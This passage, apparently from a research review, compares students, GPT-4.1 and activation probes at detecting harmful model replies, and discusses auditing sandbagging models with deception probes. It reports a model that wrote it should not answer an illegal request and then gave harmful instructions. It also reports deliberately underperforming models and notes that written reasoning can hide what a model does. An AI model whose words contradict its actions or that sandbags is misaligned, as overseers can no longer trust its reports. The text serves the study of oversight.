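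The model's reasoning was part of the difficulty. In one case the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave harmful instructions anyway. Its statements and conduct again differed, this time within a single reply. Some students judged by the length of the reasoning or by words such as "illegal", but noticed that neither was a consistent guide.

The first group may also have learned little from its examples. One student found the task intuitive enough not to look back at them. Another spent more than an hour on them without finding a strategy, and a third estimated that studying them properly would take at least 12 hours. It may be fairer to say the result shows that 100 labelled examples are of little use to a busy person.

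Chan and colleagues gave the same 100 examples to a probe, a very simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its words, and it had a higher F1 score on the 60 cases than either group of students. It also outperformed GPT-4.1, which was given the written reasoning and the labelled examples. The study used small models whose safety training had been weakened by later training in mathematics and science, and the only behaviour studied was whether they refused. Written reasoning may since have become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is one reason he wants tools that look inside the model.

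Taylor and colleagues' auditors used probes to look for deception, and the probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models but also wrongly flagged honest models. A probe of this kind also needs labelled examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect. Chan and colleagues could supply them because they knew they were looking for harmful answers, but an auditor who has not yet thought of a model's unintended goal has no examples of it to label.
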